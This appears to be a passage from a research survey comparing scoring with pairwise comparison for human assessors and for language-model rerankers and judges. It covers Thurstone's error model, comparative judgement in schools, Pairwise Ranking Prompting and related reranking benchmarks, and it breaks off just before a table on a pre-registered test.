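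Suppose that an assessor's score for a document is its true quality plus an error, that errors have variance σ², and that the errors for two documents have correlation ρ. The order of the scores depends on their difference. By the formula that Thurstone used for the difference between two impressions, the error in this difference has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ).

If the errors in two scores are uncorrelated, the difference between the scores has twice the error variance of a single score. If the correlation between the errors, ρ, is above 0.5, the difference has less error variance than either score. At ρ = 1, the errors cancel.

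The obvious source of shared error is the assessor's strictness, since a strict assessor marks both documents down. Suppose two documents are truly one grade apart and the error variance σ² is 1, of which 0.75 comes from the assessor's strictness and 0.25 from misjudging the particular document. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of ranking the two documents in the wrong order depends on who judges them and when.

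| Situation | ρ | Variance of the difference | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assessors score one document each | 0 | 2 | 24% |
| One assessor scores both, but her standards drift in between | 0.25 | 1.5 | 21% |
| One assessor judges both with the same strictness | 0.75 | 0.5 | 8% |

The last row applies whether the assessor compares the documents or scores them one after the other, because strictness cancels in the subtraction. Shah and colleagues mention biased and drifting raters as a reason to prefer comparisons. But they converted each worker's scores separately, using consecutive answers, so a constant bias had already cancelled and drift had little time to build up. Their results need another explanation, perhaps that the workers had trouble turning an impression into a number, just as someone can hear that one note is higher than another without knowing either frequency in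 hertz.

Shared error matters more when different people score different items, as when an exam board divides essays among its examiners. If the examiners received similar batches, an analyst can estimate each examiner's strictness and adjust the marks for it. Comparisons don't need this correction, and they also avoid losing distinctions that it can't restore. For example, a lenient assessor using grades from 0 to 3 may give a 3 to both a good document and an excellent one.

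Errors can also be negatively correlated. If an excellent document makes its neighbour look worse than it is, as Thurstone suspected happened with handwriting samples, judging them together adds noise. With ρ = −0.25, the chance of the wrong order in the example rises to 26%.

### Absolute judgement in psychology

Psychologists have long known that people are poor at placing things on an absolute scale. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reviewed experiments in which listeners learned a number for each of several tones, then heard one tone at a time and gave its number. They rarely confused four tones, but made frequent mistakes with five or more. Adding more tones never raised the information in their answers above about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart. Yet people can distinguish far more tones than that when they hear one directly after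 another.

If relevance judgements had the same limit as judgements of pitch, a five-grade scale, which needs 2.3 bits, would use nearly all of an assessor's capacity, and a scale from 0 to 100 would add little information. But documents are much more complex than tones that differ only in pitch, and Miller found that people can distinguish more items when the items differ in several ways at once.

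In a 2005 paper, *Absolute identification by relative judgment*, Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater went further and proposed that people have no lasting internal scale for such tasks and identify each tone by how much it differs from the previous one. If they are right, the data processing objection would apply to scores instead, because scores would be derived from comparisons. Their proposal would also explain why a score often depends on what the judge saw just before.

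Shah and colleagues cite this paper to support the view that comparing is often easier than scoring. Others doubt that such evidence carries over to complex work. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, examine the claim that comparison is a valid way to assess pupils because people are better at comparative than absolute judgement. They argue that the literature treats the underlying psychology superficially. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied by summarising a decade of research on the method's validity and reliability. But a method can work well even if the usual psychological explanation for it is wrong. Research on human perception also doesn't show whether language models compare better than they score.

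### How accurate must comparisons be?

A comparison carries a full bit only if it is always right. If each item is equally likely to be better and the judge errs at a fixed rate, a comparison carries 0.67 bits at a 6% error rate, 0.28 bits at 20% and only 0.03 bits at 40%. The workers who compared paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes had an error rate of 40%, so each answer provided almost no information. Comparing is worthwhile only if it reduces noise enough to make up for giving a coarser answer than a score.

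Shah and colleagues put this trade-off in a theorem. Suppose that n judgements are spread evenly over d items, or over all pairs of items. Scores have noise with standard deviation σ_c. Comparisons follow Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation σ_o in the difference between two items. For scoring, the smallest worst-case squared error per item is

d σ_c² / n.

For comparing, it lies between

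0.0008 κ × d σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × d σ_o² / n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the furthest that any item's quality can lie from the average. The factor d/n appears in both cases. Once there are enough judgements, the choice between scoring and comparing therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, and not on the number of items or judgements.

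The theorem's two bounds are too far apart to locate the break-even point. If B equals σ_o, κ is 0.022. Comparing is then certain to be better only if scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and scoring is certain to be better only if scores are less than about 1/200 as noisy as comparisons. Almost every real task falls between these two thresholds.

When the items are close in quality and the pool is large, a standard large-sample calculation gives a squared error for comparing of about (π/4) × d σ_o² / n, so comparing is better if σ_o is less than 1.13 times σ_c. If each score comes from a different assessor, and a comparison has the noise variance given by the formula for shared error, 2σ_c²(1 − ρ), then comparing is better when ρ is above 0.36. Comparisons have 0.39 times the squared error of the same number of scores at the strict assessor's ρ of 0.75, and 1.57 times as much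 with no shared error. Comparisons are less useful when the items are far apart. For two items that differ by 2σ_o, a comparison provides about a fifth as much information about the gap as it does for two equal items.

Shah and colleagues also checked how well the combined answers of five workers recovered the true values in three tasks. They fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons, averaged the scores, and put both sets of estimates on the same scale as the true values. The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The first number in each cell is again for comparing.

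| Task | Squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358, 0.350 | 0.277, 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168, 0.330 | 0.547, 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444, 0.508 | 0.513, 0.304 |

Comparing gave a better order than scoring in all three tasks, but for spelling mistakes it was no better at recovering the values. So comparing may be better when only the ranking matters, and scoring when the values matter.

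The result for city distances looks doubtful. A rank correlation of 0.085 means the scores put only 54% of pairs in the right order. That fits the 46% error in the 2014 table but not the revised figure of 20%, and the later paper repeats the correlation. The piano notes are therefore better evidence that comparing can recover values more accurately than scoring. The researchers advise collecting a few answers of both kinds on items with known values, measuring the noise, and then choosing the method.

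### Search assessors

Experienced search assessors may behave differently from casual online workers. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) studied six Microsoft employees with experience judging web pages. They judged the top five results from each of three search engines for 51 real queries from Microsoft's search engine, an average of 11.9 different pages per query. For some queries, an assessor graded pages one at a time as Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect. For others, the assessor saw two pages side by side and chose the better one, with no option to call them equal. The assessor could also discard a page as bad with a separate button.

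When one assessor preferred one page to another, a second assessor who compared the same pages agreed about 76% of the time. Preferences inferred from grades agreed only about 66% of the time. But given how often the assessors used each grade, two randomly chosen pages would get the same grade about a quarter of the time. Carterette and colleagues broke these ties at random, which lowers agreement on tied pairs to 50%.

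They then checked how much the result depends on this choice. Direct comparison is still significantly more consistent if assessors would have agreed on up to about 70% of the tied pairs, but grades are more consistent if they would have agreed on more than 80%. Such high agreement seems unlikely, because the assessors agreed on only 76% of pairs overall, and two pages with the same grade should be harder than average to tell apart. But much of the advantage may exist because a five-grade scale can't record small differences, so a finer scale might reduce it.

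In a third version of the task, assessors could say that they "definitely" preferred a page. When one assessor did so, another preferred the same page more than 80% of the time, but "definitely" preferred it only 13% to 25% of the time. The assessors agreed fairly well on which page was better but poorly on how much better, as one would expect if they had no common scale.

Comparing was also faster, with a median of 2.87 seconds per comparison and 6.33 seconds per grade. Part of the difference came from familiarity, since each page appeared in several comparisons, but even the first time a page appeared the median was only 3.89 seconds. Comparing every pair can still take longer overall. At the median speeds, grading 15 pages takes about 95 seconds, while comparing all 105 pairs takes about 300.

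The assessors' preferences were transitive more than 99% of the time, so a sorting algorithm could skip most of those comparisons. Together with discarding bad pages, this cut the number of comparisons for 15 pages to about 40. Making them takes roughly 115 seconds, which is still slightly longer than grading the pages.

### Comparative judgement in schools

In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners compare pupils' essays or other work in pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their decisions into scores. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, says the method can produce extremely reliable results, particularly in its adaptive form, which uses the results so far to pair essays that seem close in quality.

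Reliability here means the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate this figure, to above 0.8 even when the judgements are random.

To see how this can happen, suppose that 16 essays are equally good and the judges flip coins. After four rounds, about one essay will have won every time, however the system chooses the pairs. With random pairing, its opponents were mostly average, so the model gives it a moderately high score. With adaptive pairing, its opponent in every round was also unbeaten, so the model rates those opponents as strong and gives the winner a very high score. Essays that keep losing get very low scores for the same reason. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula treats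 the spread as real differences in quality, even though the essays are equally good.

The inflation also occurs with real work. For English essays written by 16-year-olds, adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after a correction based on comparing every pair in a subset of the essays. Non-adaptive pairing gave 0.72, yet its scores agreed slightly better with other measures of the pupils' ability. Without adaptive pairing, judges typically need at least 14 comparisons per essay for a reliability of 0.7 and 37 for 0.9, which for 100 essays means 700 and 1,850 comparisons in total.

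Benton and Gallacher claim that much of comparative judgement's apparent advantage comes from its statistical model rather than from comparing. They applied such a model to ordinary marks from essays with several markers, and compared how well the raw and modelled marks predicted other results. Such a model can remove differences in strictness between markers, which comparisons cancel automatically. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* tries the reverse, replacing the modelled scores in published comparative judgement studies with raw ones. This made the results less reliable or less valid in only about a fifth of cases. The model therefore seems to matter less for comparisons than the claim might suggest, but this doesn't show that comparisons work better than marks given the same statistical treatment.

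England's exam regulator, Ofqual, tested whether putting essays in order is more reliable than marking them in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, by Holmes, Black and Morin. Schools Week reported in *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* that paired comparison was as reliable as traditional marking, but not more reliable. It matched the predictive accuracy of having two examiners mark each essay, and took significantly less time. Examiners' training and mark schemes give them a shared scale, which the Mechanical Turk workers guessing at frequencies in hertz did not have. This may be why comparing helped the examiners less.

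## How do language models rank documents by comparing them in pairs?

A language model can rank documents by reading two at a time, choosing the more relevant one and counting each document's wins. In 2023 this gave much better rankings than asking the same model whether each document was relevant, but it took 99 times as many model calls. Better pointwise prompts have since closed much of the gap in ranking quality. Several leading rerankers now score documents one at a time, and some of them were trained on comparisons.

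### Does sorting scores require calibration?

A common pointwise prompt in 2023 gave the model a query and one passage, and asked whether the passage answered the query. The passage's score was 1 plus the probability of "Yes" if the model answered "Yes", and 1 minus the probability of "No" if it answered "No". A passage with a 60% probability of "Yes" scored 1.6, and one with a 70% probability of "No" scored 0.3.

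Qin and colleagues argue that sorting such scores requires the model to be calibrated across prompts, since each passage has its own prompt. This calibration is very hard to achieve and unnecessary, because a ranking needs only relative order. They also object that the scores depend on the model's output probabilities, which the GPT-4 interface did not provide at the time.

Taken literally, the argument overstates what ranking requires of scores. As the earlier examples showed, badly calibrated scores can still sort documents correctly. Sorting requires only that, for a given query, a more relevant document gets a higher score. Scores for different queries don't have to be comparable, because each ranking covers only one query.

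*Consolidating Ranking and Relevance Predictions of Large Language Models through Post-Processing* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's yes/no scores with scores based on pairwise wins. On the 2019 TREC queries, the yes/no scores were better calibrated but ranked documents less well. Their calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual relevance in small groups of documents, was 0.117, compared with 0.345 for the pairwise scores. Their nDCG over the first ten positions was 64.6 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for the pairwise scores.

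Errors damage a ranking when they differ between passages for the same query. For example, a model might answer "Yes" more readily when a passage is long or repeats the query's words. Reading both passages in one prompt may reduce such errors, but this is not logically guaranteed. The calibration argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that models make fewer of these errors when they compare passages.

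### Pairwise Ranking Prompting step by step

Qin and colleagues introduced a method called Pairwise Ranking Prompting. The prompt gives the query and two passages, labelled A and B, asks which is more relevant, and ends by telling the model to output one of the two labels. A program can either read the generated answer or compare the probabilities of the two labels. The two approaches gave almost the same nDCG, and only about 0.02% of the generated answers had the wrong format.

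Because the order of the passages can influence the answer, the program asks about each pair twice, swapping the passages the second time. If the same passage wins both times, it gets one point. If the answers disagree, the pair is a tie and each passage gets half a point:

score = number of wins + ½ × number of ties.

The four Salvation Army passages form six pairs, which take 12 calls. Suppose A wins all its comparisons, D loses all its comparisons, and the model picks whichever of B and C comes first. Then A scores 3, B and C score 1.5 each, and D scores 0. Tied passages keep the order they had before reranking, which in these experiments came from BM25, a long-established formula that matches the words of the query with those of the document.

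Comparing all 4,950 pairs of 100 documents in both orders takes 9,900 model calls, while pointwise scoring takes 100. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. Yan and colleagues estimate that each call takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second of GPU time, so one query needs at least 99 seconds of GPU time.

Qin and colleagues also tested two variants that need fewer calls. One uses heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm that needs roughly 1,000 comparisons, or 2,000 calls, for 100 documents. The other makes repeated passes through the list from the bottom up, comparing each pair of neighbours and swapping them if the lower one wins. If the Salvation Army passages start in the worst order and the model makes no mistakes, the passes would change the list as follows.

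| Stage | Order |
|---|---|
| Start | D, C, B, A |
| After one pass | A, D, C, B |
| After two passes | A, B, D, C |
| After three passes | A, B, C, D |

Each pass moves the best remaining document to its correct place, so ten passes find the top ten. For 100 documents, this takes at most 990 comparisons, or 1,980 calls at two calls per comparison.

### The results from 2023

The main experiments used FLAN-UL2, an open Google model with 20 billion parameters, to rerank the 100 passages that BM25 ranked highest. The test sets were the TREC queries from 2019 and 2020 and seven datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tasks from different fields.

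| Method | Calls per query | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | BEIR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0 | 50.58 | 47.96 | 45.23 |
| Yes/no scoring | 100 | 64.61 | 65.39 | 45.24 |
| All pairs | 9,900 | 72.42 | 70.68 | 52.78 |
| Heapsort | about 2,000 | 71.88 | 69.43 | 49.79 |
| Ten sliding passes | up to 1,980 | 72.65 | 70.46 | 53.55 |

Comparing all pairs raised nDCG by 5 to 8 points over yes/no scoring with the same model. On BEIR, yes/no scoring was no better on average than the keyword ranking it started from. The pairwise results were close to those of RankT5, a reranker trained on human relevance labels, which scored 72.95, 69.63 and 53.34. Listwise ranking with GPT-4, a far larger model, reached 75.59 and 70.56 on the two TREC sets.

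Heapsort did worse than comparing all pairs, probably because a single wrong comparison can permanently misplace a document. When all pairs are compared and documents are ranked by their number of wins, each document's position depends on 99 comparisons, so one error has less effect. This is consistent with the guarantees for AUC that ranking by wins has.

Ten sliding passes had the best average on BEIR, but only because of Touché, a dataset for finding arguments on controversial questions. On Touché, BM25 alone scored 44.2, ten passes scored 37.9 and comparing all pairs scored 29.7, so the method that changed BM25's order less had an advantage. On the other six datasets, comparing all pairs averaged 56.6 and ten passes averaged 56.2.

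The sliding method's results depend on the starting order. When Qin and colleagues reversed the BM25 list for the 2019 queries, the method's score fell from 72.65 to 64.84 with ten passes and from 57.58 to 26.04 with one. Comparing all pairs was almost unaffected, going from 72.42 to 72.40. A model with perfectly consistent answers would find the same top ten in ten passes from any starting order, so the ten-pass drop must come from ties and contradictory answers. A tie leaves two passages where they are, which helps if the starting order is good and hurts if it is bad.

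### Giving the scorer a finer scale

The pointwise method in these experiments was crude because a yes/no question lets the model express partial relevance only through the probability of its answer. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether finer scales would help. They used four large models from 2024 and ten public datasets (the two TREC sets and eight from BEIR), again with BM25's top 100.

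For pointwise scoring, the model read one document at a time and returned a whole number on a scale with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 points. The prompt described each point in words. For listwise ranking, the model ordered 20 documents at a time, and a sorting procedure combined these short lists into a full ranking. GPT-4o had the following results, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Method | Average nDCG |
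|---|---|
| 2-point scale | 52.7 |
| 3-point scale | 55.8 |
| 5-point scale | 56.8 |
| 7-point scale | 57.4 |
| 11-point scale | 57.1 |
| Listwise ranking | 58.5 |

Moving from a two-point scale to a seven-point scale closed about four-fifths of the gap. Part of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties, since a two-point scale divides 100 documents into only two groups. The outcome also varied among the four models when they all used the 11-point scale.

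| Model | 11-point scale | Listwise ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.2 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.1 | 58.2 |

Listwise ranking was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all on DBpedia, SciFact or News. It used about 3.4 times as many tokens because its windows overlapped and it went over the top of the list more than once.

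A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, especially on test sets as small as the TREC ones, which have 43 and 54 queries. The models may also have seen the public test data during training, and Godfrey and colleagues point out that memorized answers could make the two methods look more alike than they are. They therefore built two private datasets from 334 questions about US tax law, one with labels for whole documents and the other for passages. Listwise ranking was significantly better on these datasets in nearly every case. It gained 2 to 3 points with GPT-4o and around 6 with Llama.

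In the study, models also ranked a list and scored its documents in the same answer. These scores had a significantly higher AUC than pointwise scores in 10 of the 40 combinations, and a significantly lower AUC in at least 15. A list may thus improve a model's ordering without improving its scores. The experiments did not include pairwise prompts, so they provide only indirect evidence about Qin and colleagues' method.

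### Four prompt formats on one model

*RankSteer* directly compares pairwise, listwise and setwise prompts on eight BEIR datasets, using the same model throughout (Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024). In setwise prompting, the model sees several passages and picks the most relevant one, and repeated picks build up the ranking.

| Prompt | Average nDCG |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | 41.3 |
| Grades from 0 to 4 | 44.7 |
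| Yes/no, with a role for the model | 45.4 |
| Setwise | 46.1 |
| Pairwise | 47.0 |
| Listwise | 48.3 |

The plain yes/no prompt made the ranking worse than BM25 alone, which scored 43.6. Adding a role to that prompt closed about 70% of its gap to pairwise ranking, even though the model still saw only one passage at a time. *RankSteer* then shifted the model's internal activations in a direction found from relevant and irrelevant passages for five queries, which raised the average only slightly, to 45.9. Much of the advantage first credited to comparing passages therefore came from one weak pointwise prompt, although an advantage of about 1 to 2 points remained.

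Papers from this period disagree about the order of the other formats. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* describes listwise ranking as more accurate than pointwise and pairwise ranking. *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) places pairwise ahead of setwise and says that listwise methods typically do badly without a very capable model such as GPT-4. The Llama results support placing pairwise ahead of setwise, but not the claim about listwise methods.

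The disagreement partly reflects how quickly models have changed. When Qin and colleagues gave FLAN-UL2 a listwise prompt, very few of its outputs were usable because it often named only a few documents or simply listed them by number. Two years later, a model with fewer than half as many parameters did best with listwise prompts.

### The cost of each format

The number of calls doesn't fully measure the computation required, because a listwise prompt is much longer than a pointwise one. The table therefore also lists the total number of passages the model processes when reranking 100 candidates. The setwise row assumes ten passages per prompt and uses the formula for sliding passes in *SPD* (2026). The listwise row assumes a single pass with a window of 20 passages that moves up ten passages at a time.

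| Method | Calls | Passages read |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 100 | 100 |
| All pairs, both orders | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Ten sliding passes over pairs, both orders | up to 1,980 | up to 3,960 |
| Ten sliding passes, setwise | about 110 | about 1,100 |
| One listwise pass | 9 | 180 |

Listwise ranking is efficient because a single answer settles many pairs. An order of 20 passages implies the result of all 190 comparisons between them, and a sorting algorithm would need at least 61 pairwise comparisons to find it. *ListK* (2026) notes more generally that listwise answers carry more information per token than pairwise ones. However, the nine calls must run one after another because each window contains the top-ranked passages from the one below it, whereas pointwise calls can all run at once.

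Pairwise ranking can also work with far fewer calls. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) tests algorithms that choose each comparison based on earlier results, and presents each pair to the model in one random order instead of both. With the 3-billion-parameter model FLAN-T5-XL and a budget of 200 calls, the best of these algorithms reached an average nDCG of about 68 on the two TREC sets, compared with 59 for sliding passes. Qin and colleagues' all-pairs method averaged 68.9 with the same model and 9,900 calls. Choosing pairs well can therefore reduce the number of calls to about twice that of pointwise ranking, with little loss of quality.

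### Adjusting scores to match the comparisons

Win counts can't serve as relevance labels because they depend on which other documents are being compared. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with two queries that have three documents each. For the first query, a slightly relevant document beats two irrelevant ones and scores 2. For the second, a highly relevant document beats two fairly good ones and also scores 2. The worst document for the second query scores 0, even though it is more relevant than the two irrelevant documents for the first query, which score 0.5 each.

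Their solution combines both kinds of judgement from the same model. The model first rates each document separately, using the probability of "Yes", and then compares the documents in pairs. An optimisation program finds the smallest changes to the ratings that make them agree with the comparisons:

minimise Σ δᵢ², subject to ratingᵢ + δᵢ ≥ ratingⱼ + δⱼ whenever i ranks above j.

Suppose the Salvation Army passages A, B, C and D have ratings of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, but the comparisons put B above C. The smallest change that makes the ratings no longer contradict the comparisons moves B and C to 0.5 and leaves A and D unchanged. When the comparisons give a complete order, this adjustment is isotonic regression, with the order taken from the model instead of from human labels.

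The table shows results with FLAN-UL2. Each cell lists nDCG, where higher is better, followed by calibration error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Ratings | Pairwise wins | Adjusted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 64.6, 0.117 | 72.4, 0.345 | 72.4, 0.108 |
| TREC 2020 | 65.4, 0.099 | 70.7, 0.369 | 70.5, 0.087 |
| TREC-Covid | 70.3, 0.205 | 82.3, 0.234 | 82.2, 0.199 |
| DBpedia | 30.6, 0.136 | 46.1, 0.436 | 46.0, 0.130 |
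| Robust04 | 53.0, 0.065 | 55.5, 0.415 | 55.3, 0.065 |

The adjusted ratings rank documents almost exactly as well as the pairwise wins do, and they are calibrated about as well as the original ratings or slightly better. Nearly all the information about the scale comes from the ratings. When Yan and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with BM25 scores on the 2020 queries, nDCG stayed at 70.6, but the calibration error rose from 0.087 to 0.294.

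The optimisation takes about a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor, so the comparisons take up almost all of the computing time. To reduce it, the researchers compared only the ten highest-rated documents with all the others, which takes 945 pairs instead of 4,950. This worked nearly as well on the TREC queries. On DBpedia, nDCG fell from 46.0 to 40.3, probably because the right ten documents were not rated highly enough to be selected.

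### Training a scorer on comparisons

A search engine can avoid comparing documents for every query by using comparisons only as training data. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a larger model's pairwise answers to train a small model to score single passages. In *zELO*, Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025) first fit a score to each document from the comparisons, then train a model on those scores. Their employer, ZeroEntropy, which sells search software, used the method to train its reranker zerank-1.

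One training pipeline retrieved 100 documents for each of 112,000 queries. Three large language models compared one random pair of documents per query, each giving a preference between −1 and 1. The pipeline rounded each answer to −1, 0 or 1, averaged the three, and trained a smaller model to predict the result. The smaller model then made 400 comparisons per query, or about 45 million in total, while the large models gave only 336,000 answers in the first round of training.

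The 400 pairs come from four random cycles. Each cycle links all 100 documents in a ring, so every document appears in exactly eight comparisons. The cycles cover only 8% of the possible pairs, but the overlapping rings keep the chains between documents short, which limits the build-up of error. In the company's tests, random cycles converged faster than randomly chosen pairs to the scores given by a full set of comparisons.

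The researchers fitted Thurstone's model to the results because it matched the data better than Bradley–Terry. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, using squared error, to predict the fitted score from the query and a single document. The finished reranker is therefore pointwise and needs one call per document.

A second round of training corrected some of the reranker's mistakes. Whenever the reranker ranked the document with the best human label too low, the three large models compared that document with the one just above it. The researchers added the answer to the training data and repeated the later steps. This round used human labels, although the paper elsewhere describes the method as needing none.

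Pipitone and colleagues report an average nDCG of 76.8 for zerank-1, against 70.9 for a commercial reranker from Cohere, at a similar speed. They also report that zerank-1 ranked documents much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Gemini compared them in pairs. These are a company's tests of its own product, and they don't isolate the effect of training on pairwise comparisons. Isolating it would require a second model trained on the same queries and documents, but with pointwise scores from the same large models.

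The method's scores also lack a common zero point across queries, because Pipitone and colleagues make the fitted scores for each query sum to zero. The trained model may therefore rank each query's documents well, even though a single cut-off score may not work for all queries.

### Current rerankers

In the most recent tests, the leading rerankers score documents individually, but which one comes first depends on the relevance labels. Schmidt and colleagues compared 14 rerankers from six developers on NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR. Qwen3-Reranker-8B led with an nDCG of 74.7 on the benchmark's own labels, and ZeroEntropy's three models came last with 66.5 to 67.0. On labels that Schmidt and colleagues derived from a language model's judgements, ZeroEntropy's zerank-2 and zerank-1 came first and second, with 87.2 and 87.1, and Qwen3-Reranker-8B fell to ninth.

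A metric based on a language model's preferences could favour rerankers trained on such preferences. To check this, the researchers had human annotators judge the results without knowing which reranker had produced them. In 66 decided contests, the new labels favoured a ZeroEntropy model and the benchmark labels favoured its rival, and the annotators sided with the ZeroEntropy model in 78.8% of these. The researchers work for Cohere, which sells two of the competing rerankers, so they had no commercial reason to promote ZeroEntropy's. By NIST's grades for the TREC queries, zerank-2 ranked 14th of 18 systems in 2019 and 9th in 2020, but it was not significantly behind the leader in either year.

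*A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) compares trained rerankers with prompted models on 14 datasets. Six come from BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes several steps of reasoning. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. The averages below give each dataset equal weight.

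| Reranker | All 14 datasets | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, grades 0 to 3 | 43.2 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, grades 0 to 3 | 42.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, yes/no | 42.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, pointwise | 42.4 | 18.4 |
| RankZephyr-7B, listwise | 41.8 | 19.6 |
| BM25 | 32.1 | 16.5 |

The overall averages are close, and a pointwise reranker with 0.6 billion parameters matches a listwise one with 7 billion. Jev's graded scoring cost 80% less than GPT-4o-mini's and was up to 28 times faster. But on BRIGHT, GPT-4o-mini clearly outperformed both trained rerankers, even though it dates from 2024.

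Ebrahimi and colleagues also had Jev and GPT-4o-mini choose the best of all 100 passages at once, and ranked the passages by their probability of being chosen. Jev averaged only 36.6 and GPT-4o-mini 33.1. They take these results as evidence of a weakness in listwise ranking, but most listwise methods show the model about 20 passages at a time, and RankZephyr did well with that approach.

Some newer rerankers generate written reasoning before they answer. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes listwise models that learned to do this through reinforcement learning, for benchmarks such as BRIGHT. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) notes that such training has improved results on reasoning-heavy searches. The written reasoning adds computation to every call, which matters most for methods that make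 thousands of calls.

It is less clear whether the strongest general models of 2026 still rank documents better by comparing them in pairs. Godfrey and colleagues tested only models from 2024, as did *RankSteer*, and Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test pairwise prompts.

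## Do language model judges compare better than they score?

In most recent tests, language models order answers, essays and outcomes more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time. Much of the advantage comes from avoiding ties, because models often give two texts the same score even when they can identify the better one. The advantage varies with the judge, the task and the scoring prompt, and in a few tests scoring was more accurate.

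The claim spread from document ranking to other kinds of text in 2024. Liusie and colleagues (2024) reported that models evaluating machine-written text agreed better with human judgement when they compared texts than when they scored them. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced PairS, which sorts texts by comparing them in pairs and temporarily keeps both possible orders when a comparison is uncertain.

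Liu and colleagues had first tried to correct the model's scores. They multiplied the model's probability for each score by how often people gave that score, then divided by how often the model gave it. If a model gives a 4 twice as often as people do, this halves the weight of a 4. For coherence, the average distance from human scores fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on summaries. They concluded that models and people use different standards when scoring, and proposed that the two differ less when comparing. The experiment supports the conclusion about scores but doesn't test the proposal about comparisons.

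### GPT-5 choosing between answers

Developers often generate several answers to a request and have a language model judge pick the best, a method called best-of-n selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this method on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each request had four candidate answers from Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random. The study treated reference labels stored with the data as the true quality of each answer.

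Landesberg's main measure is recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

GPT-5's scores achieved a recovery of only 21.0%. Their correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall, but 0.27 among answers to the same request. About three-quarters of the variation in the scores was between requests, since some requests get better answers than others from every model. That variation doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to one request.

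GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference labels tied in 16%. The small number of scores can't fully explain GPT-5's ties, because choosing among 20 scores at random, each equally often, would produce ties in only 5% of pairs.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs for which it had also given scores.

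| | From scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with ties counting half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery here involves choosing between two answers, which is easier than choosing among four. The sample also includes 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, so the overall figures are better than they would be on pairs of similar answers alone.

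In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Landesberg therefore attributes the ties more to coarse scores than to an inability to tell the answers apart. The tied pairs account for roughly four-fifths of the 20-point rise in accuracy. The rest came from pairs whose scores already differed, where the figures imply that accuracy rose from 75% to about 84%.

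Results were mixed when judges chose among four answers. Scoring did better in a small test where Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs of answers for each request. Recovery was 26.2% for scoring and 12.3% for comparing with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 requests, and 79.8% and 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 requests. Comparing also used at least twice as many tokens. But scoring with GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0% in the main study, so the 40 requests were probably not typical. Comparing did better in a larger analysis of 3,741 requests, with a recovery of 51.3% against 20.7% for scoring, although almost all of those requests lacked some of the six comparisons.

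### A pre-registered test

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) studies how to train software agents from comparisons alone. Yu also tested whether a language model is a better source of comparisons than of scores, and wrote down the analysis method and predictions beforehand. The test used 2,046 short descriptions of how a simulated lunar lander behaved from some moment until the end of its flight. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked groups of descriptions and compared some of them in pairs. The simulator's own reward determined which outcome was better. The table shows the share of pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half.

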